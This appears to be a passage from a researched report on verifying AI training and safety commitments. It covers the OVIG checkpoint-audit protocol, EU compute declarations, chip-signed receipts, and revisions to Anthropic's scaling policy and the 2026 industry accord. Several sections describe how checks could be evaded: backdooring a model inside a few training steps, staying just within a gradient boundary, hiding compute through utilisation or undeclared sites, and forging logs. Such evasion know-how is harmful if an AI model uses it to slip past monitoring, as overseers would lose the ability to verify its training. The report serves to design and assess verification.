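1. The customer publishes the starting model, the data, the order of the batches and all other settings. Somebody trains honestly for a few intervals, repeats them on different chips and records how far the gradients differ. The boundary is three times those differences, and it goes on the blockchain.
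2. The provider trains the model and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights it is training, at the end of each interval.
3. The provider posts two Merkle roots, one for the finished model and one for the sequence of checkpoints.
4. A random value that did not exist when the provider posted the roots, such as the hash of a later block, determines which intervals a committee will check. If the committee checks 5% of them, that makes 25.
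5. The provider hands over the checkpoints at both ends of each chosen interval. Every committee member starts from the first checkpoint, repeats the 2,000 steps and compares the gradient at its own end point with the gradient at the provider's. The majority decides.
6. If all 25 intervals pass, the provider receives its payment and gets its deposit back. If one fails, it loses the payment and some or all of the deposit.

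The boundary has to be set before training starts. Otherwise a customer could set it so tight that honest work fails, or a provider could press for one loose enough to let its shortcuts pass. The roots have to be fixed before the draw because a provider that knew which 25 intervals would be drawn could do those honestly and fake the rest.

The checkpoints also form a chain from the published starting model to the model that the customer receives, with each interval starting at the checkpoint where the previous one ended. A provider that trains one model honestly but delivers another must therefore make the switch inside some interval, where the committee may find it.

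### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose the provider cheats in a share f of the intervals and the committee draws k of them. Each draw has a probability of about 1 − f of hitting an honest interval. The cheat escapes only if all k draws do, so

P(caught) ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^k

If a tenth of the intervals are bad (f = 0.1) and the committee checks 20 of them (k = 20), a cheating provider escapes with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The formula therefore gives an 87.8% chance of catching the provider. The exact chance is slightly higher because the committee never draws the same interval twice, and with 50 bad intervals among 500 it is 88.4%. To reach 99%, the committee needs 44 draws by the formula. The smart contract must accept only the provider's first pair of roots. If the provider could post new ones after an unlucky draw, it would need only about eight attempts on average to escape a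 20-interval check.

The result depends on the number of draws and barely on the length of the run. If the same run were split into 50,000 short intervals, 44 draws would cover less than 0.1% of the work, but the provider would have to save a hundred times as many checkpoints. *SciCheck* (2026), a similar design for scientists' training runs, reduces the storage needed by posting a root and drawing intervals after each pass through the data, so the scientist can then delete the checkpoints that nobody will ask for.

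Random checks are much weaker against a provider that cheats only once. If one interval in 500 is bad, 25 draws find it only 5% of the time, and one interval may be enough for a backdoor. In one of Su and colleagues' experiments, manipulating 100 steps in a run of 10,000 was enough to change a model's answer to a chosen input, and this worked for all ten inputs they tried on each of two models. Those 100 steps would fit inside a 2,000-step interval. OVIG relies on the deposit to deter this kind of cheating. Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of $493 for a run that by their figures needs about $22 of computing, which is consistent with a 5% chance of detection.

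### What the experiments found

The formula assumes that the committee recognises every bad interval it examines. Su and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, an older text model (BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5). They mostly trained a small part of each model, such as 25 million of Qwen's weights. For each test they cheated in 200 of 1,000 intervals and then checked all 1,000. OVIG rejected the 200 and accepted the 800 honest ones, whichever of four kinds of cheating they used. For Qwen with one-step intervals, the differences were far outside the boundary:

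| What the provider did | Typical gradient difference, as a multiple of the boundary |
|---|---|
| Used only nine of the ten parts of a batch | 39,000 |
| Reused a gradient from an earlier step | 300,000 |
| Calculated with lower precision than it had promised | 9,500 |
| Changed one word, or part of a word, in the input | 720 |

A cleverer provider would find the boundary and stay just inside it. Su and colleagues simulated this with 100 inputs per model that the model had classified or completed correctly by a narrow margin. The simulated provider tried to change each answer to the model's second choice. With no check, it succeeded for 86 of the 100 inputs on Qwen and for all of them on BERT and ResNet. When it had to stay inside OVIG's boundary, it never succeeded, even with 2,000-step intervals. At that length, every attack on Qwen and ResNet got past an older method that compares weights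 instead of gradients. Testing the finished model would not have helped the customer much, since a successful attack on ResNet lowered its accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

False alarms are rare per interval, but an honest provider loses its payment if a single interval fails. Before Su and colleagues tripled the boundary, at most 13 of 3,000 honest steps failed. With the tripled boundary, the worst false-alarm rate was 1.1%, which occurred when they set the boundary on mathematics problems and then applied it to training on general instructions. At that rate, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 intervals about 24% of the time. The deposit calculation allows for a false alarm in only 0.5% of audits, so a provider would be unwise to accept a boundary set for a different job.

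Su and colleagues projected the computing and storage needed for the million-step run from measurements on one consumer graphics card, on which the training would take about 33 hours. A committee of five that checks 5% of the intervals adds 14.3% to the computing. At the same rate, checking every interval would take the committee about 92 hours, nearly three times as long as the training. The 14.3% figure depends on long intervals. With one-step intervals, the committee would have to load and verify 50,000 pairs of checkpoints, and the total computing would rise to 16 times that of unchecked training. The provider's storage would rise from 46 gigabytes to 91 terabytes.

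The blockchain's share of the cost is small. The audit used about 800,000 gas on a test network. The same amount of gas on Ethereum's main network would have cost about 8 cents in late November 2026 and about $8 a week later.

### The assumptions in a frontier run

Su and colleagues designed OVIG for contractors, not for a frontier developer that wants to prove something about its own training run. The first two of its six assumptions are that nobody can change the roots after the provider posts them and that nobody can predict the draw. Both would also hold for a frontier developer.

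**The audit needs an honest majority on the committee.** Three corrupt members out of five can pass a fraudulent run or fail an honest one. A lazy member could also vote to accept without repeating any of the training, and would nearly always agree with the others. For a small model, a customer can choose among many people who own a suitable graphics card. But if a frontier run cost $100 million, each member would need roughly $5 million of computing and access to a very large cluster to repeat 5% of it. Most organisations with such a cluster are the developer's competitors or suppliers.

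The audit needs an honest boundary. The customer sets it or hires someone to do so, and the committee checks the result. A developer training its own model has no customer, so an outsider would have to set the boundary. Su and colleagues also warn that a boundary may stop being valid after substantial changes to the training method or hardware, which developers may well make during a long run.

The blockchain holds only hashes, which cannot replace a lost checkpoint. A missing checkpoint must count as a failed check, because otherwise someone who cheated could claim to have lost the checkpoints that would reveal it. A frontier developer could probably store the checkpoints needed. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights at 810 gigabytes. It considers 81 terabytes, enough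 for a hundred checkpoints, modest for a cluster that trains a model of this size.

The assumption also requires the provider to show this evidence to the committee, and this half clearly fails. OVIG requires a public starting model and public data, and the committee receives the checkpoints. A frontier developer would therefore be giving its training data and weights to the organisations most able to use them. Su and colleagues leave privacy to future work.

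**Financially motivated participants**

A deposit can deter a contractor who hopes to save a few dollars on computing, but it is less likely to deter a developer that would gain more from a false claim than the largest deposit it would agree to post.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the privacy problem, but proofs about a model's answers are further along than proofs about its training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic has released software for proving which model wrote an answer. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still lists how best to check training by random audit as an open question. Proofs of training also tend to reveal the model's architecture. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check these proofs in private and issue a certificate, but this would again require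 a trusted third party.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to keep the architecture secret too. The developer repeats the chosen step on its own machines and proves, without showing the weights, that the results match the hashes it published during training. Their method has no boundary because they would force the chips to give the same result every time. This slowed the training of a model with seven billion weights by 1.6% to 8.2%. They estimate that the whole system would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of a frontier run and that a working prototype is about three years away. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each word), reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which matter at the frontier.

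They also point out that the developer produces all the hashes, so it could fabricate a consistent record of computations that its cluster never performed. OVIG has the same weakness. As a remedy, they propose a device, owned by the auditor, that records the traffic between the developer's machines during the run.

### What an escrow agent could do instead

In OVIG, the blockchain timestamps the commitments, supplies the random value and handles the money. A neutral escrow agent, such as a bank or a law firm, could do all this with a signed log. It would hold the payment and the deposit, give both sides a signed receipt for the two roots, and then wait for a public source of random numbers to publish its next value. Su and colleagues allow for such a source as an alternative to a block hash. An agent colluding with the provider could swap the roots after seeing the random value, but the customer's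 receipt would expose this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly have an auditor sign the final hash before anyone reveals the random value for the audit.

A smart contract removes the risk that a dishonest agent will steal the deposit or refuse to pay. But the contract pays according to the committee's vote, so three corrupt members can still misdirect the money. The customer and provider therefore have to trust a third party either way. If they can agree on five committee members, they can probably agree on someone to hold the deposit.

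The blockchain makes more sense for an online market where strangers in different countries trade small training jobs than for a frontier developer, which has a few well-known counterparties and can afford a lawyer. A law firm would charge far more than $22 to oversee a $22 job, while a smart contract can serve thousands of customers who have never met.

### Ledger-backed records on sale

Several companies already sell AI records with a blockchain behind them, though they rely on hardware or software controls and do not repeat the training. EQTY Lab, a start-up, announced Verifiable Compute with Intel and NVIDIA in December 2024. According to Hedera (2024), whose blockchain the product uses, it works as follows:

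1. The customer trains or runs a model inside protected hardware on Intel and NVIDIA chips.
2. The hardware signs attestations of the code and data it processed.
3. EQTY Lab's software combines the attestations into a manifest, a file that describes the whole process.
4. The software anchors the manifest on Hedera, which gives it a public timestamp.

A timestamp protects a manifest in the same way that it protects the signature on an old log, and it doesn't have to come from a blockchain. If someone discovers in 2027 how to forge a chip's attestations, a manifest timestamped in 2026 remains credible, unless an attacker had already found the flaw by the time of the timestamp and kept it secret.

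The manifest can leave out the secrets that OVIG exposes. In the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison described a demonstration with MindEye 2, a medical-imaging model. The manifest contained no details of the model or the data, but an auditor could verify the test results without repeating the work. Morrison put the computing overhead at 10%. However, the auditor has to trust the chips, and the manifest doesn't record any training on unprotected machines.

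All these descriptions come from people with a commercial interest. Morrison works for EQTY Lab, Hedera runs the ledger, and Anand Pashupathy, who wrote that the product "sets a new standard for Confidential AI", works for Intel. Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) advertises a 400,000-fold speed advantage over "conventional cryptographic methods". This probably compares hardware attestation with mathematical proofs, which do not require trust in a chip maker. Hedera's two accounts also give different launch dates, early 2025 in the first and 2026 in the second, and neither names a frontier developer as a customer.

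A newer product records how companies use AI. IT Business Net's *AI Standards Announces Verifiable AI Governance Platform for the Proof Economy* (2026), a company announcement, describes software that enforces a customer's rules while an AI system is running and anchors proof of each "governed decision" to a public ledger. The ledger would have no entry for a decision that bypassed the software.

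## Declarations of computing power used by frontier developers

Every entry in a developer's record of its computing power can be correct even if the record omits a whole training run. The European Union now requires developers that offer general-purpose AI models there to notify the European Commission, its executive, of any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

### What developers must tell the EU

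The EU's AI Act presumes that such a model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the Act's text as of July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model passes the threshold or it becomes clear that it will, and to supply evidence. If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has reported, it can add the model to the systemic-risk class. This can work for a model on sale, because anyone can test its abilities, but outsiders have little evidence about a model that only the company's own staff use.

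According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the notification should give the developer's estimate of total training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and describe how the developer arrived at it. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so they should make the estimate before the main training run starts. They may use any method, provided they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

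Under the guidelines, failed experiments do not count towards X if the developer discards the results, and neither do safety tests. Operations used to generate private training data do count. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the operations for all 100 count.

The declared computing power stays confidential. The European Commission publishes a list of the models but must protect trade secrets when doing so. It gives developers an email address for notifications on a page that also describes the 10²⁵ threshold as "currently under review".

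Since August 2, 2026, the Commission can punish a false or missing notification. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The powers listed in the guidelines do not include entering a data centre to count chips. The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The EU can therefore judge and penalise developers, but it still depends largely on their own documents for the facts.

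### Declared and undeclared uses

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, work out how an inspector could establish the facts. They had treaties between rival countries in mind, but a regulator checking a company faces the same two tasks, and each task can fail in two ways:

- **Checking the declared uses.** The developer may have lied about what it did, or it may have truthfully declared something that breaks the rules.
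- **Finding undeclared uses.** The developer may have used known chips for secret work, or it may have chips that the inspector doesn't know about.

A developer that wants to hide a run will choose whichever of these four the inspector checks least well. A system that verifies every declared operation but never looks for hidden chips is therefore weak overall.

The proposal is called "Six Layers" after its six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence services. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually support both tasks by itself. They limit the system to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so that universities and small companies can ignore it.

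### Receipts from 50,000 chips

The EU's guidelines let a developer calculate its total from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the most operations a chip can do per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that maximum it actually achieves. Take a run on 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days:

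C = 50,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

This is about 16 times the EU's threshold, which the run would pass on its sixth day. The developer would know that from its plans before the run began.

An inspector could check the figure with signed receipts from the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how a chip could produce them, and a log like those for web certificates could preserve them:

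1. Each chip creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, and the inspector receives the public key before training starts.
2. A meter on the chip counts clock cycles or some other sign of work.
3. Every hour, the chip signs a receipt with its identity, the time and the count.
4. At the end of the day, the developer puts all the receipts into a Merkle tree and sends the root to the log.
5. The inspector obtains the receipts, checks that they produce the logged root, verifies the signatures and adds up the counts.

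The chips produce 1.2 million receipts a day, and the log stores only the 32-byte root of each day's hash tree. If a court later needs to see one receipt, the developer can prove that it was in that day's tree with 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, without revealing the other receipts. Storage is not an obstacle. One day's signatures take up 77 megabytes with today's short signatures and 4 gigabytes with the post-quantum signature ML-DSA-65. The ML-DSA-65 signatures for the whole run take up about 360 gigabytes, which is less than one checkpoint of a large model.

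Outsiders cannot guess the receipts from the root, because each receipt includes a signature that only the chip can produce. A hash of the declared total would still need a secret random value, because there are so few plausible totals that outsiders could try them all.

A developer could also withhold receipts. If the inspector has a list of the chips, the receipts for each chip should cover 24 hours a day, and the developer needs to explain any gap. Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip could also keep a secure count of the receipts it has issued, so that the inspector can tell when one is missing.

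| Job | Who or what does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the wording and date | Log | The regulator can keep each root and detect a later change |
| Record what happens | Chips and log | The chips sign the receipts, and the log preserves the daily root |
| Establish the facts | Inspector | Somebody has to check the chips and look for others |
| Judge compliance | Inspector | Somebody has to decide which experiments count |
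| Apply a consequence | Inspector, through the regulator | A fine requires legal authority |

None of these jobs needs a blockchain. A blockchain could hold the daily root, but if there is an accepted regulator, this would only duplicate the regulator's copy. A blockchain becomes more useful if the parties to an agreement cannot accept any inspector or record-keeper.

### Making the chip-hours add up

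Receipts can also help with the second task. The run above uses 50,000 chips for 2,160 hours, or 108 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of those chip-hours, the same chips could not also have done another large run in that time. Scher and Thiergart describe this as showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation, and Baker and colleagues call it compute accounting.

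A chip can do very different amounts of work in an hour. Baker and colleagues report utilisation from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the programmers' skill. Suppose the inspector has only power meters, which show that the chips were busy for 90 days. The developer declares 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, but has secretly reached 50%. It finishes the declared run in 72 days and can use the whole cluster for the other 18 to do another 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the EU's threshold. Its declaration would still match the meter readings.

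If the inspector assumed 50% from the start, an honest developer that manages only 40% would seem to have 18 days missing. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on similar runs and, if necessary, helping the developer to reach it. They also suggest comparing the chips' pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce, although a developer might be able to fake the expected pattern.

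A meter that counts operations would avoid some of this guesswork, but its total would not match an honest EU declaration either. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. The EU's guidelines exclude these repeated operations, but a meter on the chip would count them. If the developer repeats the entire forward pass of each training step, in which the model processes the data, the metered total will be about a third higher than the declared one. The inspector therefore needs to know how the training program works, and may have to rerun parts of it.

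On a declaration of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, the guidelines' 30% margin amounts to 4.8 × 10²⁵, which leaves room for an entire undeclared model above the threshold. The declaration is still accurate enough to show that the declared model is above the threshold, which is all that the EU's rule requires. To show that the declarations are complete, the accounts would have to be much more precise.

### Compared with Alice and Bob's contract

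The contract for Alice's household data used a trusted server for frequent checks and a blockchain for the payment. The same considerations apply to the training run, but their importance changes:

| | Alice and Bob's data sale | The 50,000-chip run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Fees made it too expensive to check 168 requests on Ethereum | A daily root would cost about $1,500 a year even at the average fee of 2018, and far less now |
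| Privacy | The readings are private, but a public record of the payment may be acceptable | The receipts and the total are secret, and even the dates of entries can reveal something |
| Consistency | A late confirmation could make the server reject a valid request | Nothing waits for the daily entry, but all regulators must see the same one |

The daily entry needs a rule for late receipts to prevent a small version of the voucher problem. A receipt that arrives after midnight should go into the next day's tree with its original hour. Otherwise, an inspector might think a chip is missing when the network was only slow.

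In Alice's contract, every request for her data had to pass through a gateway that consulted the third party, so the third party's record of requests was complete. A training run has no such gateway, and a developer can start the run without anyone else's permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes, in effect, adding a gateway to each chip. A second processor would sit between the chip and everything connected to it, inside an enclosure that erases the signing keys if anyone tries to open it.

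These processors could also combine their signed claims into a single statement, such as that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, without revealing the exact number. That would be enough for a regulator that only needs to know whether the model is above that threshold. But this covers only chips that have a gateway, so an inspector would still have to look for chips without one.

### What the dates give away

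Suppose the developer sends a root to a public log only on days when it trains a model. Competitors cannot read the receipts, but they see 90 daily entries in a row and then none. If they know from news reports that the developer has about 50,000 chips of a certain type, and assume 30% to 50% utilisation, they can work out that the run used between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. They also know when training ended and can guess when the new model will go on sale.

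The remedy is for the developer to send one root every midnight, whether or not it has trained anything. Idle chips still produce receipts, with a count near zero, and the root is always 32 bytes long. A missed day would then give the inspector a reason to ask questions. Corrections should wait for the next scheduled entry, since an unscheduled one would attract attention.

The size of the tree can also reveal how many chips the developer has. Public logs usually show their number of entries, so anyone can divide 1.2 million by 24 to get the number of chips. The developer can prevent this by padding each day's tree to the same size with random entries. A tree with 2²³ places has room for almost 350,000 chips, and each proof needs only two more hashes. Inspectors can ignore the padding, because only entries with a chip's signature count towards the total. All the company's data centres should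 share one tree, because separate trees would reveal when a new site opened.

The EU's procedure could leak information in the same way. A developer may have to notify the Commission before training begins. If the Commission added the model to its public list immediately, competitors would learn of a training run that had barely started. The Commission's duty to protect trade secrets gives it a reason to delay the listing.

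### Three ways to cheat

**Altering a past figure.** Suppose that in December the developer wants to make it appear that it used less computing power in March than it declared. The log exposes this if the regulator or anyone else outside the company has kept March's roots, because altered receipts will not produce the same roots. The developer would also need the chips' private keys to sign new receipts. The log protects the detailed evidence, which stays with the developer. The notification itself does not need a log, because the Commission has a copy.

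A developer could report 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations to the Commission and half as many to a regulator in another country. Confidentiality rules may prevent the two regulators from comparing the figures. The developer could support the lie by showing each regulator a different version of its log. A witness can prevent this by co-signing only one root for each day. The regulators could also compare roots directly without revealing their figures to each other. A blockchain would work too, since both regulators would read the same entry.

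Two countries can reach different totals without any fraud, because they may count different things. For example, only one may include repeated operations. Each regulator should therefore calculate its own total from the same receipts, and the witness only has to check that both regulators have the same receipts.

**Omitting a data centre.** The developer has another 10,000 chips at a site it has never declared. At the same speed and over the same 90 days, they perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's threshold. The log is still consistent and the witness has co-signed every root. A blockchain would preserve the same incomplete record. Evidence of the omission has to come from outside the log, as it does for an undeclared cylinder of uranium.

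An inventory of chips is probably the best starting point. If the manufacturer delivered 60,000 chips and receipts come from only 50,000 of them, the inspector can ask where the others are. Baker and colleagues would follow random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, although chips already in use would be harder to trace. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, while a developer can spread one training run over many small sites. An inventory would miss rented chips, so the inspector would also need the cloud providers' records.

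Electricity use is harder to hide than a log entry. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, the secret site's 10,000 chips need 15 megawatts, and the grid operator will have a record of the supply unless the developer generates its own. But that record shows only that something is running there, not what it is. Satellite images don't show what a site is running either, and they can miss one that is underground or looks like an ordinary warehouse.

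Employees may also expose a false declaration. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including most of the people who build and maintain data centres. They propose regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, so that attending one does not identify anyone as a whistleblower. A determined company could restrict the secret to a small, loyal group, and this will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know.

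### How ready the hardware is

The methods that need the least technology are the ones inspectors could use soonest. Whistleblower programmes and interviews already exist in other industries. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if developers or governments gave them access. In November 2024 they judged that the vast majority of the other methods needed years of research.

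The technology for chip receipts partly exists. Some chips can already check their own software when they start and sign statements about their work, and programmers have published a limited version of the necessary certificates. But Baker and colleagues expected the security features of 2025 chips and the next generation to be breakable, citing 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in comparable Intel and AMD technology. A developer that extracted a chip's key could sign any receipt it wanted. If the fault is in the hardware, a software update may not fix it, and replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

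Using separate devices avoids replacing the chips, but a device that copies the traffic between servers might have to handle 100 gigabytes a second. That would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the device could keep only samples. Copying the faster traffic between individual chips would require new hardware designs. Power meters are much simpler. A meter on each server's power supply could count chip-hours if seals and cameras protected it from tampering, but converting chip-hours into a count of operations is still a research problem.

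The tamper-proof enclosure is the most ambitious of these devices. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues were more cautious in April 2025. They were confident that some version was feasible, but expected compromises on security in early ones.

A developer could start a log before any of this is in place by sending a daily root of its ordinary usage records. Its own software produces those records and its staff could falsify them, so the log would not guarantee that they are true. But the developer would have to invent any false records the same day, before it knew what a whistleblower, a power bill or a chip inventory might later contradict.

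## Deployment pledges that companies can revise

A company may have good reasons to change a deployment pledge, which concerns what it will do in the future, whereas the only honest reason to change a declaration of the computing power it has already used is to correct a mistake. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models, eight times since 2023.

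### From a promise to pause to public goals

In the first version, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. If it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the later versions:

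| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Keeps the promise to pause, but replaces tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from a danger threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next level by the time Anthropic builds models at the current one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires the stricter security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
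| 3.0, February 2026 | Rewrites the policy and drops the unilateral promise to pause |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may still pause when no rule requires it |
| 3.2 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Give trustees a say over outside reviewers, adjust two danger thresholds and require Anthropic to disclose redactions |

In the entry for version 2.0, Anthropic still wrote of its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of targets for itself, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

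Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers at a comparable cost or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will also wait until it has matched them. It does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with a competitor that has not contained the risk.

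Anthropic argues that it eased its safety restrictions because the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company pauses and the others do not, it says, the least careful companies set the pace and the paused company can no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

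The case against the change is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer, and competition is the main reason it would. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before it could be tested. Its remaining promises depend on its own view of its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether those promises apply. The withdrawal may also matter beyond Anthropic because, according to GovAI, policies of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

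In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, someone at Anthropic expected the loss of "hard commitments" to upset people. The writer said that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. But the writer conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". An immutable copy of the 2023 policy would not have held Anthropic to those commitments, because its text allowed revisions.

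On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and presents the company's own steps towards them as voluntary. A company can evidently pause releases without a binding promise, but it then also decides when to resume them. A halt to "general release" may also still allow internal use or release to selected customers.

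### The accord of September 29

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page agreement with President Trump. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four commitments. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the White House in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

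| Commitment | First deadlines |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
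| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

Anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could comply by signing a contract for a small job with no end date.

The accord contains no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but Duball notes that Trump left it out when he named the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

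### Who chooses, pays and accredits the auditors

Under the accord, each company hires and presumably pays its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then audit them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would profit from such rules, but Mascellino's summary of the accord also contains no definition of an independent auditor.

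Anthropic has written its own rules for the outsiders who review its risk reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their revenue and reputation should not "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would meet the revenue condition. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. Unless the trustees ask for more, Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need.

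An industry body could take this choice away from the individual company. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test models before deployment. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerage firms pay for and a government agency supervises. Government supervision would matter for the AI body too, because the companies would have an interest in lenient rules, but the accord does not provide it.

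Opinions on self-regulation largely follow the speakers' general views. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, compares the future auditors to accounting firms that verify legal compliance. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group that does not sell audits, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

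Accrediting auditors would help only if they had good auditing methods. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### The pledge as a program

Suppose a developer wants a program to enforce the promise "we will not release model M before tester T has signed a report". A programmer would turn it into an event, a condition and an action:

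```
EVENT      the developer asks to open model M to customers
CONDITION  the log contains a report that
             - names the hash of M's files
             - carries a valid signature from T
             - has a date before the request
ACTION     if the condition holds, allow the release
           if not, refuse it and log the attempt
```

This works only if the release must pass through the program, for instance because customers' software rejects any model without T's signature. Otherwise, the program can react only after somebody reports the release.

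The rule is also easier to satisfy than most readers of the pledge would expect, because the report doesn't have to be favourable. The program would allow the release even if T signed a report saying that M helps amateurs make chemical weapons. T could add "pass" or "fail" to the report for the program to read, but the program would then only be carrying out T's judgement.

| Words in the pledge | What a program can check | What a person has to decide |
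|---|---|---|
| "model M" | The released files have the hash named in the report | Whether M with a new system prompt is still M |
| "tester T" | The signature matches T's public key | Whether T is independent and had enough access |
| "has signed a report" | A signed file exists and is older than the request | Whether the tests were good enough |
| "release" | When customers' software first accepted M | Whether internal use or a preview for twenty customers counts |

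If the pledge also required "adequate safeguards", a program could check that a file named "safeguards" existed, but not that the safeguards were adequate.

Real policies contain many conditions like this. One way for a model to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to double in speed. If progress normally amounts to a 9-fold gain each year, doubling its speed would fit two years' gains into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A program could check whether the measured gain reaches 81-fold. But the threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the speed-up. Anthropic has already reworded the threshold twice because it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

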